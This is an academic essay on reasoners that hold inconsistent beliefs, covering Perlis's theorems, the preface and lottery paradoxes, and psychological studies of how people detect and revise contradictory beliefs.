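Believing that all one's beliefs are true is often worse than believing that some are mistaken. Perlis notes that the belief "all my beliefs are true" frequently leads to inconsistency in a reasoner that can make statements about its own beliefs, if it also follows the fairly uncontroversial rule that once it has inferred a statement, it may infer that it believes it. A designer therefore can't ensure that such a reasoner is consistent just by making it confident.

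### The two theorems

Perlis repaired Israel's argument by replacing "all my beliefs" with a list. The agent doesn't need to survey everything it believes, only the conclusions it has reached by default. He defined three kinds of reasoner:

- A *quandaried* reasoner believes that the members of some finite, explicitly listed set of its own beliefs are not all true.
- A *recollective* reasoner can list all its past default conclusions. For each one, it either still holds the conclusion and believes that it does, or has withdrawn it and believes that it has.
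- A *Socratic* reasoner believes that at least one of the default conclusions it still holds is false. It also understands falsehood in the ordinary way, so that if "Tweety flies" is false, then Tweety does not fly.

**Theorem 1.** No quandaried reasoner is consistent.

The reasoner believes each of the statements B1, B2, …, Bn, and it also believes "B1, B2, …, Bn are not all true". These n + 1 beliefs cannot all be true together, so the reasoner is inconsistent.

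**Theorem 2.** No reasoner that is both recollective and Socratic is consistent.

1. Being Socratic, the reasoner believes that some default conclusion it still holds is false.
2. Being recollective, it believes that its default conclusions are exactly B1, B2, …, Bn, so the false one must be among these.
3. It knows which of them it has withdrawn, so the false one must be among the rest. Call these C1, C2, …, Ck.
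4. It therefore believes that C1, C2, …, Ck are not all true.
5. But it still holds every one of them. It is quandaried, and by Theorem 1 it is inconsistent.

If the reasoner has withdrawn all its default conclusions, the contradiction occurs at step 3, because the reasoner then believes both that it still holds a false default conclusion and that it holds no default conclusions.

These beliefs need not include a direct contradiction, but a reasoner that draws every classical consequence of them will derive one, and from it every other statement. Perlis did not regard this as hopeless. He expected a working system to enter and leave the quandaried state as it found and corrected errors.

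### A thousand birds

In Perlis's example, a reasoner has concluded by default that each of 1,000 birds can fly. It knows that such conclusions are error-prone, so it also believes that at least one of these birds can't fly. Its beliefs are now inconsistent, although nobody has given it a false report.

The Socratic belief is easy to justify here. Suppose that each judgement is 99% reliable and that the errors are independent. The probability that all 1,000 are true is 0.99 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 0.00004, and on average ten of them are wrong. For smaller collections the case is weaker:

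| Number of default conclusions | Probability that all are true |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 459 | just under 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

Theorem 2 holds for any number of conclusions, but a reasoner that has drawn only ten should not be Socratic, because it is probably right about all of them. At 459 conclusions, "at least one of these is false" becomes as well supported as each conclusion. The calculation also assumes that the judgements are independent. If all 1,000 came from one field guide that had a 99% chance of being entirely right and was otherwise badly wrong, there would be a 99% chance that they were all true, and the Socratic belief would probably be false.

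Perlis imagined a zookeeper looking after the birds to show how such beliefs could guide action. The keeper won't leave any cage door open or ask the vet to look at any particular bird, because he believes of each one that it is healthy and can fly. Yet he worries when the vet is late for work, because he also believes some of the birds are ill.

The formal systems can stay consistent in this case only by giving up useful conclusions. If the reasoner knows that at least one of the listed birds can't fly, default logic produces a separate extension for each bird that might be the exception. A cautious reasoner then concludes that exactly one bird can't fly, but nothing about any particular bird. Circumscription gives the same result. McDermott and Doyle's logic does worse because its default is an axiom that every bird that can consistently be assumed to fly does fly. A reasoner that admits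 the rule has an exception contradicts this axiom, whether or not it remembers any past conclusions.

A bold reasoner can pick one extension without knowing whether it is the right one. Chan (1992), in *The Zoo Keeper's Paradox*, calculated how well this works for ten eagles when exactly one is sick. If the reasoner picks the sick eagle at random, it has a one in ten chance of being right about all ten birds and is otherwise right about eight, for an average of 8.2. Chan considered this good enough when mistakes do little harm. But Perlis's zookeeper, who believes of every eagle that it can fly, is right about nine every time, so his inconsistent beliefs contain more truths about the individual birds, on average, than the bold reasoner's consistent ones.

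### The preface and the lottery

Philosophers had found the same pattern in the beliefs of careful people. In *The Paradox of the Preface*, Makinson (1965) started from academic authors' habit of thanking their colleagues and then accepting the blame for any remaining errors. Suppose an author has checked each statement s1, s2, …, sn in a book and believes it. Because readers found mistakes in the author's earlier books, the author also believes that at least one of these statements is false. Each belief is reasonable, but together they are inconsistent, which makes the author "quandaried" in Perlis's terms.

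Makinson tentatively answered that a set of beliefs can be irrational even if every belief in it is rational. He admitted that this was unwelcome, because the author would have to change some beliefs to make the set rational, and it is hard to see which ones.

The philosopher Henry Kyburg first presented the lottery paradox in 1959. *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes* (Makinson, 2012) quotes his 1970 version. A fair lottery has 1,000,000 tickets and one prize. The probability that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999999, which is surely high enough to justify accepting that it will lose. The same is true of every other ticket. If joining acceptable statements with "and" produces another acceptable statement, then it is acceptable that no ticket will win, even though one ticket will.

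The editor's introduction by Douven, in *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, reduces the problem to three principles that cannot all hold:

- It is rational to believe a statement whose probability is high enough.
- If it is rational to believe each of two statements, it is rational to believe both together.
- It is never rational to believe an explicit contradiction.

Raising the standard for "high enough" doesn't help unless it reaches certainty, because a larger lottery recreates the problem for any lower standard. Kyburg objected that people who believed only what is certain would have almost no beliefs about the world.

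The two paradoxes support the Socratic premise in different ways. In the preface paradox, the author infers from past mistakes that the book contains an error, but this book might be the exception. The rules of the lottery guarantee a winner, so the belief that some ticket will win doesn't depend on assuming that errors are independent. The bird example is closer to the preface paradox.

### Degrees of belief

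A reasoner could give every statement a probability instead of believing it outright. It would assign 0.99 to each bird being able to fly and 0.00004 to all 1,000 being able to, and these numbers are coherent. In a 1929 manuscript that Makinson cites, Frank Ramsey pointed out that a person can't assert p, q and r and add that one of them is false without self-contradiction, but can be nearly certain of each and nearly certain that one is false.

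Chan partly agreed, arguing that a rational agent needs only to believe that some of its default conclusions are *possibly* or *probably* false, which is compatible with holding all of them. He also denied that the zookeeper's behaviour shows what the keeper believes outright. Suppose the keeper thinks there is a probability p that an eagle is sick, and that closing the cage door would not harm it. If he values keeping a bird in the zoo at 1, the expected value of closing the door is 1 − p higher than that of opening it, so he should close it unless he is certain that the eagle is sick. If a closed door would instead kill a sick eagle, and he values the eagle's health at 20, he should open the door even if the chance of sickness is only one in ten.

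This is a good objection to inferring beliefs from cage doors, but the theorems don't depend on them. Chan's weaker version of the Socratic belief is harder to accept. With 1,000 birds, the probability that at least one conclusion is false is 0.99996. An agent that accepts "this bird can fly" without qualification at a probability of 0.99 has no good reason not to accept a far more probable statement the same way. It can avoid the inconsistency by using probabilities for the individual birds as well, but then it has no unqualified default conclusions left.

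Perlis would reply that such an agent still has to plan, and that a plan must treat its assumptions as true. The driver on her way to the car does not prepare for everything that could have happened to it. Doyle (1982) likewise described AI systems as jumping to conclusions when they have to decide how to act but lack solid knowledge. Decision theory can in principle account for every possibility, but 1,000 birds that may or may not fly give 2 to the power of 1,000 combinations. An agent that can't assume independence, or some other simplifying structure, would need a probability for each combination.

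Probabilities don't remove the need to notice contradictions. Perlis supposes that 99% of Quakers are pacifists and 90% of Republicans are not. Those figures are compatible, but Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican, and a planner still has to detect that it can't assume both that he is a pacifist and that he isn't.

In *Full Belief*, Kyburg offered a compromise between believing a statement outright and assigning it a probability. He began with an argument by Isaac Levi and Sidney Morgenbesser that no sane person acts as if an ordinary factual statement were true regardless of the stakes. Nobody would stake their life on such a statement to win a trifle. Kyburg therefore defined full belief relative to a range of stakes. An agent fully believes a statement at odds of r to s if it acts as if the statement were true whenever the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain is below r/s.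 Someone who fully believes at 99 to 1 that their car will start this afternoon will risk $50 to gain $1 on it without further thought. If they would have to risk $200 for the same gain, they have to consider how probable it is that the car will start.

This gives a planner the unqualified assumptions it needs and lets it determine when to stop relying on them, but it doesn't make the planner consistent. At odds of 50 to 1, the reasoner with 1,000 birds fully believes of each bird that it can fly, and also fully believes that at least one can't.

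### Refusing to combine beliefs

Kyburg accepted that outcome and gave up the second of the three principles instead. He held that a person may believe S and believe T without being committed to "S and T", and joked that people who insist on the principle everywhere suffer from "conjunctivitis". He used a die to show how the principle fails. It is reasonable to believe at odds of 5 to 1 that the next roll will not be a one, and at the same odds that it will not be a two, but only at 2 to 1 that it will be neither.

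A reasoner that follows this policy never concludes "no ticket will win" from its million beliefs that individual tickets will lose. But it must be just as cautious with other rules. Disjunctive syllogism, the last step in the proof of explosion, also draws one conclusion from two premises, so an error in either premise can make the conclusion false.

Perlis agreed that a sensible zookeeper would refuse to combine his beliefs, but pointed out that they would still be inconsistent, because they can't all be true whether or not he derives the contradiction. He may even have derived it, seen that it is impossible, and attributed it to a mistake somewhere. On this reading, Kyburg's proposal is a way to cope with Perlis's result but doesn't refute it.

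A total ban on combining beliefs would also make planning impossible, since a plan with three assumptions works only if all three are true. Makinson proposed in 2012 to keep the rule for combining beliefs but track how much each combination could add to the risk of error. The probability that a combined statement is false is never more than the sum of the probabilities that its parts are false, even if the errors are not independent. If each bird has a 1% chance of being unable to fly, a keeper who needs three of them for a flying display can be at least 97% sure that all three can fly. With 100 birds or more, the sum reaches 100%, so this limit no longer guarantees anything.

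Makinson also suggested tolerating a known inconsistency when the smallest inconsistent set of beliefs is large and removing the inconsistency would have serious drawbacks. An author could remove it by claiming that the book has no errors, which experience contradicts, or by deleting statements until only a very thin book is left. Rechecking everything is better, but only until the effort outweighs the harm the errors would do. The zookeeper easily passes the first test, because his beliefs conflict only when all 1,001 are taken together. The household robot with two reports about one cup fails it, because the two reports and a single rule are enough for a contradiction.

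### Marking conclusions as guesses

Jane Terry Nutter objected to an earlier step, from "presumably Tweety flies" to "Tweety flies". *Defaults Revisited or "Tell Me If You're Guessing"* (Nutter, 1982) describes a medical program that has information on a treatment that usually helps patients with certain symptoms but invariably kills the exceptional ones. The program should not recommend the treatment flatly just because it has no evidence that the patient is exceptional. If the illness can also be fatal, it should not stay silent either. It should report that the treatment presumably helps, and preferably list the warning signs. Nutter's later paper, *What Else Is Wrong with Non-Monotonic Logics?*, adds that systems that drop the "presumably" can no longer record that an expectation failed.

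*Default Reasoning Using Monotonic Logic* (Nutter, 1983) formalizes the idea by adding an operator that means "presumably" to ordinary logic. If any premise of an inference has the operator, so does the conclusion. "Presumably Roger flies" can be true even if Roger is a bird that doesn't fly, so a reasoner can believe both that statement and "Roger does not fly" without contradicting itself. The logic is monotonic because the reasoner never has to withdraw the "presumably" statement.

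The 1,000 birds are a problem here too. The reasoner holds "presumably this bird flies" for each of them, and also "they do not all fly". From "they do not all fly" and the guarded statements about the first 999 birds, Nutter's rule yields "presumably the last bird does not fly", although the reasoner already holds "presumably the last bird flies". The same reasoning works for every bird. Because the underlying logic is classical, the reasoner can then derive "presumably A" for any statement A, by the usual proof of explosion with "presumably" carried through each line. The firm statements remain safe, which is a real gain, but the reasoner can no longer learn anything from the guarded ones. Nutter mentions a version based on relevance logic that permits fewer inferences. She also says that when the system deduces both "presumably A" and "presumably not A", the logic by itself is no help.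 Something outside it has to treat the conflict as a signal to investigate.

Perlis also thought that the agent would drop the label as soon as it acted. A medical team either gives the treatment or doesn't, and a team that gives it relies on it to work. In a later paper, *Sources of, and exploiting, inconsistency*, Perlis considered holding incoming beliefs in a separate store until the reasoner had checked them. He objected that the reasoner has to notice a conflict before it knows which beliefs to set aside, and it can't set aside all of them all the time. Nutter's labels are still worth having, because the reasoner can use them to decide which beliefs to question first.

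### Forgetting the defaults

The remaining way to avoid inconsistency is to deny that an agent needs to remember its defaults. A reasoner that can't list them is in the same position as Israel's agent. It believes that some default conclusion is false, but it can't say which conclusions are in question, so its beliefs may be consistent.

People do forget most of their small assumptions, so this is a plausible description of them. It is less plausible for a machine that keeps a log, or for a person whose job requires one. Perlis's zookeeper has a written record of 1,000 birds in good health, and he will defend each entry while granting that some are wrong. The record need not be complete, because by Theorem 1, still holding every belief on any list while thinking that one of them is false makes him inconsistent.

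Forgetting also makes mistakes harder to correct. Perlis imagines a reasoner that concludes that Tweety can fly, learns that Tweety is an ostrich, and then has no idea why it thought so. Its beliefs are consistent, but it can't learn from the error that its rule about birds is only a rule of thumb. It also can't find the other conclusions it based on Tweety's flying. To withdraw those, it needs a record of what it assumed and what it inferred from each assumption. With that record, it can list its defaults again.

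## Do people hold contradictory beliefs without noticing?

Perlis's zookeeper can list his conflicting beliefs because he has a written record of his 1,000 birds, but most people have no such list. The preface paradox seems worse for small sets of beliefs than for large ones. Someone who says "p and q, and one of them is false" sounds irrational, but someone who says that something among all their beliefs is false sounds sensible. Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, explained this difference by the fact that nobody can survey everything they believe. Their beliefs are very likely to be inconsistent already, so they lose little by admitting an error.

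### Why nobody can check everything

A programmer can test the household robot's knowledge base by trying all 32 combinations of true and false, but 100 independent statements have 2 to the power of 100 combinations. In *How We Detect Logical Inconsistencies* (2004), the psychologists Johnson-Laird, Legrenzi and Girotto calculated that checking them all at a millionth of a second each would take more than 40 quadrillion years. In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (1988), Cherniak imagined a computer that checks one combination in the time light takes to cross a proton. Even if it had been running since the big bang, it could not have checked every combination for 138 statements.

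These figures describe the crudest method in the worst case, and modern solvers often handle far larger sets by ruling out many combinations at once. People have a tighter limit because they can compare beliefs only while those beliefs are in short-term memory. In the standard model that Cherniak describes, short-term memory holds about six meaningful items and loses them within half a minute unless the person repeats them.

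Comparing beliefs two at a time wouldn't be enough either. Johnson-Laird and his colleagues give an example based on the Chernobyl disaster, where engineers did not believe that the reactor was destroyed even after firemen showed them chunks of graphite from inside it:

- An intact reactor is safe.
- A safe reactor has no graphite lying outside it.
- This reactor is intact, and there is graphite outside it.

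Three statements can be inconsistent together even when any two of them are consistent. Cherniak guessed in 1988 that an adult's general knowledge has about 100,000 entries. Those entries form roughly 170 trillion sets of three, and checking them all at one per second would take more than five million years.

### Whales and ducks

Everyone probably has some inconsistent beliefs, but it is hard to show that a particular person does. People asked twice to estimate the percentage of the world's airports that are in the United States often give two different answers, but both are guesses. Some people explain the same disease by both microbes and witchcraft, but they may think the two work together.

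In *Do Whales Have Hair?*, a 2025 Cognitive Science Society conference paper, Sommer and Lombrozo wrote that they knew of no systematic demonstration that people hold inconsistent beliefs at the same time. They set three conditions for a convincing case: the same person must give inconsistent answers without a chance to learn anything in between, the answers must plausibly be beliefs and not guesses, and the person must acknowledge the inconsistency.

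In the first study, 500 adults in the United States each answered one of four sets of three questions. The questions in one set were whether whales have hair, whether whales are mammals, and whether all mammals have hair, in that order.

Another set of questions covered the month in which Congress certifies the presidential vote, the date in 2021 when protesters stormed the Capitol, and the official event taking place at the time. Half of this information is widely known, but a person who hears the question about the month first may not think of it.

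Some participants saw the questions in the order above, and others saw them in reverse, so they had already thought about mammals and hair when they reached the whales. Everyone could answer "I don't know", and the researchers never counted a set containing that answer as inconsistent. In the order above, 20.5% of participants gave inconsistent answers, compared with 8% in the reverse order. Only 27% of participants in the order above, and 39% in the reverse order, gave answers that were both consistent and correct.

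The researchers then showed each participant all three questions with their answers and asked whether they wanted to change any. 23% did in the harder order, against 10.7% in the easier one, and people with inconsistent answers were much more likely to want a change. Of the 83 people who wanted to change an answer, about 70% picked one that was responsible for an inconsistency. The researchers did not ask what the new answer would be, so the result doesn't show whether the changes would have removed the inconsistencies.

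People can also give inconsistent answers because they read a question in two ways. The second study, with 274 people, therefore included sets of questions such as whether all ducks lay eggs, then whether male ducks do, and then whether male ducks are ducks.

Someone who says yes to the first question is probably thinking of species of duck, and has no false belief about males. Each participant answered one set like this and one set like the whale questions, always in the harder order. They then saw their answers again and chose whether to revise them, and whether to blame their own answers or their interpretation of the question.

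| | Whale-type questions | Duck-type questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gave inconsistent answers | 21.9% | 37.7% |
| Of these, blamed their own answers | 42% | 8% |
| Of these, blamed their interpretation | 56% | 87% |

The gap between 42% and 8% is the paper's best evidence that some of the inconsistencies were real, because participants could evidently tell a mistake from a misreading. But more than half of those who answered the whale-type questions inconsistently also blamed their interpretation. Some may have said this to avoid embarrassment, though others may have been right that their interpretation was the cause.

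About 8% of all participants in the second study gave inconsistent answers, saw the need to revise them and blamed the answers themselves. Sommer and Lombrozo call this a highly conservative estimate. Each person answered only one set of questions, out of the vast number that could test anyone's beliefs. But the researchers chose questions likely to produce inconsistent answers, so the figure does not show how often randomly chosen beliefs conflict.

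The participants may also not have had a belief about whale hair before anyone asked. Someone might picture a smooth grey animal and answer no on the spot. Sommer and Lombrozo accept that the questions mostly reveal what a person is disposed to think, but argue that the conflicting dispositions were present within the same few minutes. Nobody had to act on an answer, so the study doesn't establish that these were use-beliefs in Perlis's sense, which are beliefs a person would rely on in a plan.

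People seem to need a prompt before they correct inconsistent beliefs. In *Inconsistencies Among Beliefs as a Basis for Learning via Thought Experiments*, Bascandziev found that participants expressed inconsistent beliefs across two phases of an experiment and did not spontaneously revise them.

### How people look for an inconsistency

Even with all the statements in view, a person still has to work out whether they can be true together. Johnson-Laird and colleagues propose that people try to imagine a single possibility in which every statement is true, and represent it in a *mental model*, a simplified picture with the same structure as the situation. If people find such a possibility, they judge the statements consistent, and if they don't, inconsistent. The researchers find it psychologically implausible that people instead pick a statement and try to prove its negation from the others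 by rules of logic.

This predicts that the task should be easy when the first possibility that comes to mind fits all the statements, and harder when the person has to go back and imagine another. The psychologists tested the prediction with descriptions along these lines:

- The chair is saleable exactly when it is elegant.
- It is elegant exactly when it is stable.
- It has at least one of two properties, being saleable and being stable.

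The first two statements suggest a chair that is saleable, elegant and stable, and this chair fits the last statement too. Compare a second description:

- The chair is unsaleable exactly when it is inelegant.
- It is inelegant exactly when it is unstable.
- It has at least one of two properties, being saleable and being stable.

Now the first chair that comes to mind is unsaleable, inelegant and unstable, which contradicts the last statement. The person must instead think of a saleable, elegant and stable chair. The two descriptions are logically equivalent, since "unsaleable exactly when inelegant" holds in the same situations as "saleable exactly when elegant". But participants were right 97% of the time when the first possibility that came to mind fitted and only 39% of the time when it did not. The negative words can't explain the difference, because the experimenters balanced them across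 the two types of problem.

The theory also predicts that people will make certain mistakes systematically. It holds that a mental model represents what is true in a possibility and usually leaves out what is false. This saves effort, but it causes trouble with statements like these:

- Either the tray is portable, or else it is not both beautiful and heavy.
- It is portable but not beautiful.

Most people judge that both can be true. They picture a portable tray, notice nothing in the picture about beauty, and find that the second statement fits. But "or else" means that exactly one of the two alternatives is true, which leaves two cases:

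1. The tray is portable. The other alternative must then be false, so the tray *is* both beautiful and heavy. This contradicts "not beautiful".
2. The tray is not portable. This contradicts "portable".

The statements are therefore inconsistent. To see this, a person has to keep in mind that "not both beautiful and heavy" is false in the first case, but a model of a portable tray omits that information. If the second statement is instead "the tray is not beautiful and not heavy", people correctly judge the pair consistent. A tray that is neither portable nor beautiful nor heavy makes both statements true.

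Participants were right 27% of the time on six types of problem where the theory predicts an illusion, well below the 50% expected from guessing, and 86% of the time on six types of control problem. Only 11 of the 459 participants went against the trend. The illusions persisted when the experimenters replaced "or else" with the explicit instruction that only one of the assertions was true.

Few people have beliefs of the form "portable or else not both beautiful and heavy", so the illusions may be rare outside the laboratory. But they show that people can consider two statements together and still not notice that they conflict.

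### Dead and alive

The best-known evidence that people believe contradictory things comes from studies of conspiracy theories. For *Dead and Alive* (2012), Wood, Douglas and Sutton asked 137 students at a British university how far they agreed with various theories about the death of Princess Diana. The more strongly students agreed that she faked her own death, the more they tended to agree that business enemies of the Fayed family had killed her. The correlation was 0.25, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect positive one. In a second study, with 102 students, there was a correlation of 0.21 between believing that Osama bin Laden was still alive and believing that he was already dead when American forces raided his compound.

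That correlation disappeared when the researchers controlled for how strongly each student suspected the American government of hiding something. They concluded that people who generally distrust authority find almost any unofficial story more credible, even if the stories contradict each other. Other researchers cited the result as evidence that conspiracy theorists engage in "doublethink".

But a positive correlation doesn't require anyone to believe both theories. Suppose 100 people rate "Diana was murdered" and "Diana faked her death" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

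| Number of people | Murdered | Faked her death |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 5 |

Nobody here accepts both theories, but the correlation is about 0.38 because a large group rejects both. Among the 20 people who accept a theory, the correlation is −1. The students' ratings may follow a similar pattern, since their average agreement that Diana faked her death was 1.52 on a scale from 1 to 7.

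van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues (2023), in *Just Dead, Not Alive*, tested this explanation in four studies with 7,641 adults, who also said whether they believed the official account of each event. Overall, the correlation between contradictory theories was 0.40. It was 0.43 among people who believed the official account, and −0.13 among those who rejected it. For theories on which someone would have to be both dead and alive, the correlation among people who rejected the official account was −0.25. In the last study, participants rated the conspiracy theories before anyone asked them about the official account, so the order of questions doesn't explain the result.

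There were exceptions. Among Dutch participants who rejected the official account of climate change, those who agreed more strongly that it is real but not caused by humans also agreed more strongly that it doesn't exist. Van Prooijen and colleagues also found that a small proportion of people did accept contradictory theories. They concluded that researchers had overestimated how common this is.

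Others have since defended part of the original claim with a different measure. Cruz, Miani and Lewandowsky, in *Beliefs in Conspiracy Theories Are More Often Incoherent*, note that the Diana theories can both be false but cannot both be true, so the probabilities a person gives them should add up to no more than 1. Someone who gives them 0.7 and 0.5 is incoherent, and the degree of incoherence is the distance to the nearest coherent answer, 0.6 and 0.4. *Still Very Much Dead and Alive*, a reanalysis of eight studies with 8,590 participants, found that about 40% of people with a strong tendency to believe conspiracy theories endorsed at least one incompatible theory. The strongest believers had a 91% probability of being incoherent.

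This is compatible with the negative correlations. If everyone who rejected the official account gave the two theories probabilities that added up to 1.2, but each person split that total differently, the correlation would be −1 and all of them would be incoherent. But part of the link with conspiracy belief is arithmetical, because someone who gives every conspiracy theory a low probability can't exceed a total of 1, however carelessly they reason. The earlier studies also mostly recorded agreement, and a person who ticks "agree" twice may mean only that both theories deserve consideration.

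Miani and Lewandowsky (2026), in *Beliefs & Action Selection*, report a further experiment that addresses the arithmetical problem. It included neutral topics, and pairs such as "Diana faked her own death" and "Diana did not fake her own death". The probabilities in each such pair must add up to exactly 1, so sceptics can fail the test too. Overall, they again found more incoherence among people who believed conspiracy theories.

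None of these studies is good evidence that people fail to notice contradictions, because participants rated the conflicting theories in the same questionnaire, often one right after the other. If anything, the dead-or-alive cases suggest that people tend to avoid obvious contradictions.

### Separate files or limited recall?

Cherniak's 1983 paper contains early versions of the two main explanations of how unnoticed inconsistencies persist. In one example, Smith lights a match to look inside a petrol tank and see whether it is empty. He knows that flames ignite petrol and that his match has a flame. According to Cherniak, he has filed the first belief under ways of lighting fires and the second under ways of seeing in the dark, and he searched only the second file. In another example, Jones has proved at different stages of a long derivation that a = b and that b = c, but can't work out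 whether a = c. Both beliefs concern the same subject, but Jones isn't thinking of them at the same moment.

In *The Fragmentation of Belief*, Bendaña and Mandelbaum propose that people store beliefs in separate fragments, and that different situations bring different fragments into use. On this theory, known as *fragmentation*, a person revises one of two contradictory beliefs if both are in the same fragment, but can hold both indefinitely if they are in different fragments. The philosopher David Lewis reported such a case of his own. He had believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel.

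Bendaña and Mandelbaum argue that fragments also explain how people with contradictory beliefs can act. If people consulted all their beliefs at once, someone who believed both that the bathtub was full of snakes and that it wasn't would have to act on both beliefs when they wanted to wash. If they use one fragment at a time, they can act on one of the beliefs. This resembles Kowalski's point about programs that search selectively, because a reasoner who never combines the two beliefs will not derive nonsense from them. But using one fragment at a time can also be dangerous, as when Smith acts on a file that leaves out the explosion.

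Sommer and Lombrozo tested the accessibility theory, which holds that people check beliefs against each other only when they recall them together. The theory does not assume that beliefs are divided into fragments. On this view, a large set of beliefs is normally inconsistent, and researchers need to explain how people achieve any consistency at all.

The whale experiment fits the accessibility theory well. The three questions are about one topic, so fragments organised by topic should have kept the answers consistent. Changing the order alone also made inconsistent answers less common. Sommer and Lombrozo add that fragments no longer explain anything if each is so small that it holds a single statement. A defender of fragmentation could reply that people may organise beliefs by where they learned them. Someone might know from school that whales are mammals, and from photographs that they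 look smooth. Sommer and Lombrozo concede that current versions of the fragmentation theory may make no definite prediction about their questions.

The strongest evidence for fragmentation comes from corrections that people remember but don't fully use. Bendaña and Mandelbaum describe an experiment in which participants read thirteen messages about a warehouse fire. The fifth reported cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in the room where the fire began, and for some participants the next message withdrew this. Ten minutes later, 90% of those who had seen the correction still referred to the paint or the gas in their answers. One person, asked about the toxic fumes, wrote "Burning paint". But over 90% of those who received the immediate correction could recall it. On the fragmentation theory, they stored the report and the correction separately, and questions about causes prompted them to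 retrieve the report.

Limited recall could produce the same result. A question about fumes brings paint to mind, and the correction gave people no other cause to think of. A similar doubt applies to experiments on "choice blindness", in which people defend an opinion opposite to the one they have just given. Participants first agreed that an action harming the innocent can be morally permissible. Experimenters then secretly changed "permissible" to "forbidden", and some participants explained why they agreed with the new version. Bendaña and Mandelbaum infer that these people held both opinions in different fragments, but the participants could also have made up a reason for the statement in front of them.

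The tray illusion is evidence that neither theory is complete. Most participants missed the conflict even though they had both statements in front of them, so neither separate storage nor failure of recall explains the mistake. To notice a conflict, people who have brought their beliefs together still need a model of the situation that contains the relevant facts.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum see no important difference between having two stores of beliefs and using one at a time, and having a single store of which a person can reach only half. They say they have no idea what evidence would distinguish bad organisation from bad search. Their theory also claims that people keep several copies of the same belief in different fragments, which could help, because a correction might then change one copy and leave the others unchanged. Conditioning experiments show something like this. A dog that learns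 in one room to expect food at the sound of a bell can stop salivating at the bell in a second room, then start again on returning to the first.

Sommer and Lombrozo asked for revisions immediately and did not test whether they lasted. Under the theory of multiple copies, some of the old answers should return if the same people are asked about whale hair a few weeks later in a different setting. If people have only one stored belief and have corrected it, the new answer should last, apart from ordinary forgetting.

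## What do people do with a contradiction they have noticed?

When Sommer and Lombrozo showed people their own inconsistent answers about whales, many wanted to change one, but the researchers did not ask what the new answer would be. Other psychologists have given people conflicting statements, told them to make sense of the conflict, and recorded which statement they reinterpreted, doubted or dropped.

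### "Yes and no"

A speaker who answers a question with "yes and no" seems to assert and deny the same thing. In *Reasoning about apparent contradictions*, Sharpe and Lacroix (1999) asked 24 adults and 48 children aged three and a half to eight to explain such an answer. As Anderson and colleagues describe the task, a story character finishes dinner, and a companion asks, "Did you like your supper?" The character replies, "Yes and no", and adds that they liked it and didn't like it.

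About 70% of participants, including some four-year-olds, took the character to mean that one part of the supper was good and another part wasn't. Two adults and nine children thought the supper was average, so neither "liked" nor "didn't like" quite fitted. Four adults and one child thought the character had disliked it and was being polite. Nobody resolved the contradiction in any other way.

An earlier study, *Resolving apparent contradictions* (1996), found much the same when the question was whether an essay was good. The overwhelming majority of 40 adults divided the essay into parts, such as a good thesis and a bad argument. Three-year-olds could do something similar after suitable preparation.

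All these answers remove the contradiction, since "the soup was good" and "the fish was bad" can both be true. But people who say "yes and no" usually mean something sensible, and listeners know this, so these experiments mainly test how people interpret a speaker. The problem is harder when two witnesses disagree about where a cup is. No reading of "on the table" makes it compatible with "in the dishwasher", so one report must be wrong, or at least out of date.

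### Which belief people give up

Suppose someone wants to send a parcel to a colleague who is away. They believe that whenever she is in New York and the Rangers are playing at home, she stays at a certain hotel. They also believe she is in New York and the Rangers are playing at home. Someone at the hotel says she isn't staying there. If they trust this answer, they must give up the rule or one of the other two beliefs, and they can't determine which by logic alone.

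*Belief Change as Propositional Update* (Elio and Pelletier, 1997) reports that people gave up "if … then" rules more readily than plain facts, although dropping either would have restored consistency. The preference was stronger for everyday stories than for symbols.

Renée Elio (1997) then varied the kind of rule in *What to Believe When Inferences are Contradicted*. People read problems such as this one: if someone poured water on the campfire, it went out; someone did pour water on it; but it did not go out. They rated how far they still believed the rule and the fact, from 1 (disbelieve) to 7 (believe). Their ratings depended heavily on the number of *disabling factors*, things that can prevent an effect even when its usual cause is present. When a rule had few disabling factors and few alternative causes, such as the rule that a finger bleeds when it is cut, people trusted the rule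 (5.1) more than the fact (3.3). When a rule had many of both, such as the rule that a car slows down when someone presses the brake, they trusted the fact more (4.7 against 3.7). Of all the kinds of rule, they trusted promises least (3.3).

In *How to Disbelieve p->q*, Elio (1998) asked two groups of 21 students which of the two beliefs they would give up and how they would rewrite it. The last two columns of the table cover only students who chose to give up the rule.

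| Kind of rule | Example | Gave up the rule | Added a condition | Weakened it to "usually" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause, few disabling factors | If Mary jumps in the pool, she gets wet | 57% | 60% | 30% |
| Cause, many disabling factors | If John studies hard, he does well on the test | 74% | 66% | 27% |
| Promise | If Susan finishes the report by the weekend, her boss will give her a day off | 84% | 31% | 41% |
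| Familiar definition | If a mineral is a diamond, it is made of compressed carbon | 39% | 3% | 63% |
| Unfamiliar definition | If a plant is an equisetum, it spreads by creeping root stems | 45% | 7% | 81% |

Students who "gave up" a rule rarely rejected it. They added conditions, writing for example that a finger bleeds if the cut is deep enough, or that a gun doesn't fire if someone pulls the trigger and there are no bullets in it. When they knew too little to suggest a condition, as with the equisetum, they mostly just added "usually". Elio calls this a quick and dirty way to get rid of a contradiction. Most of these rewritten rules are defaults of the kind Reiter formalized, and Byrne's library experiment suggests that people may have understood many of the original rules as defaults from the start.

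People who gave up the fact instead mostly just denied it, saying that Joe did not cut his finger. When the contradiction involved a definition, they often questioned the observation and wrote that the mineral had only appeared to be a diamond.

The preference for giving up rules depends partly on the choices people have. In a version of the 1997 task that also let them say they were uncertain about both beliefs, 43% kept the rule even when it had many disabling factors, and only 33% disbelieved it. The effect of disabling factors is more reliable, since it appears in the ratings and in both kinds of choice.

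Politzer and Carles (2001), in *Belief revision and uncertain reasoning*, suspected that earlier experiments had given people too little opportunity to express doubt. They told 80 business students in Paris a story about a space flight in which two people each state a premise, and then an indisputable fact contradicts what follows from the premises. The students could deny either premise, doubt either premise, or write an answer of their own. They chose doubt 77.8% of the time and denial 16.6% of the time. Of the 75 students whose answers allowed a comparison, 63 chose doubt more often than denial, and three did the opposite.

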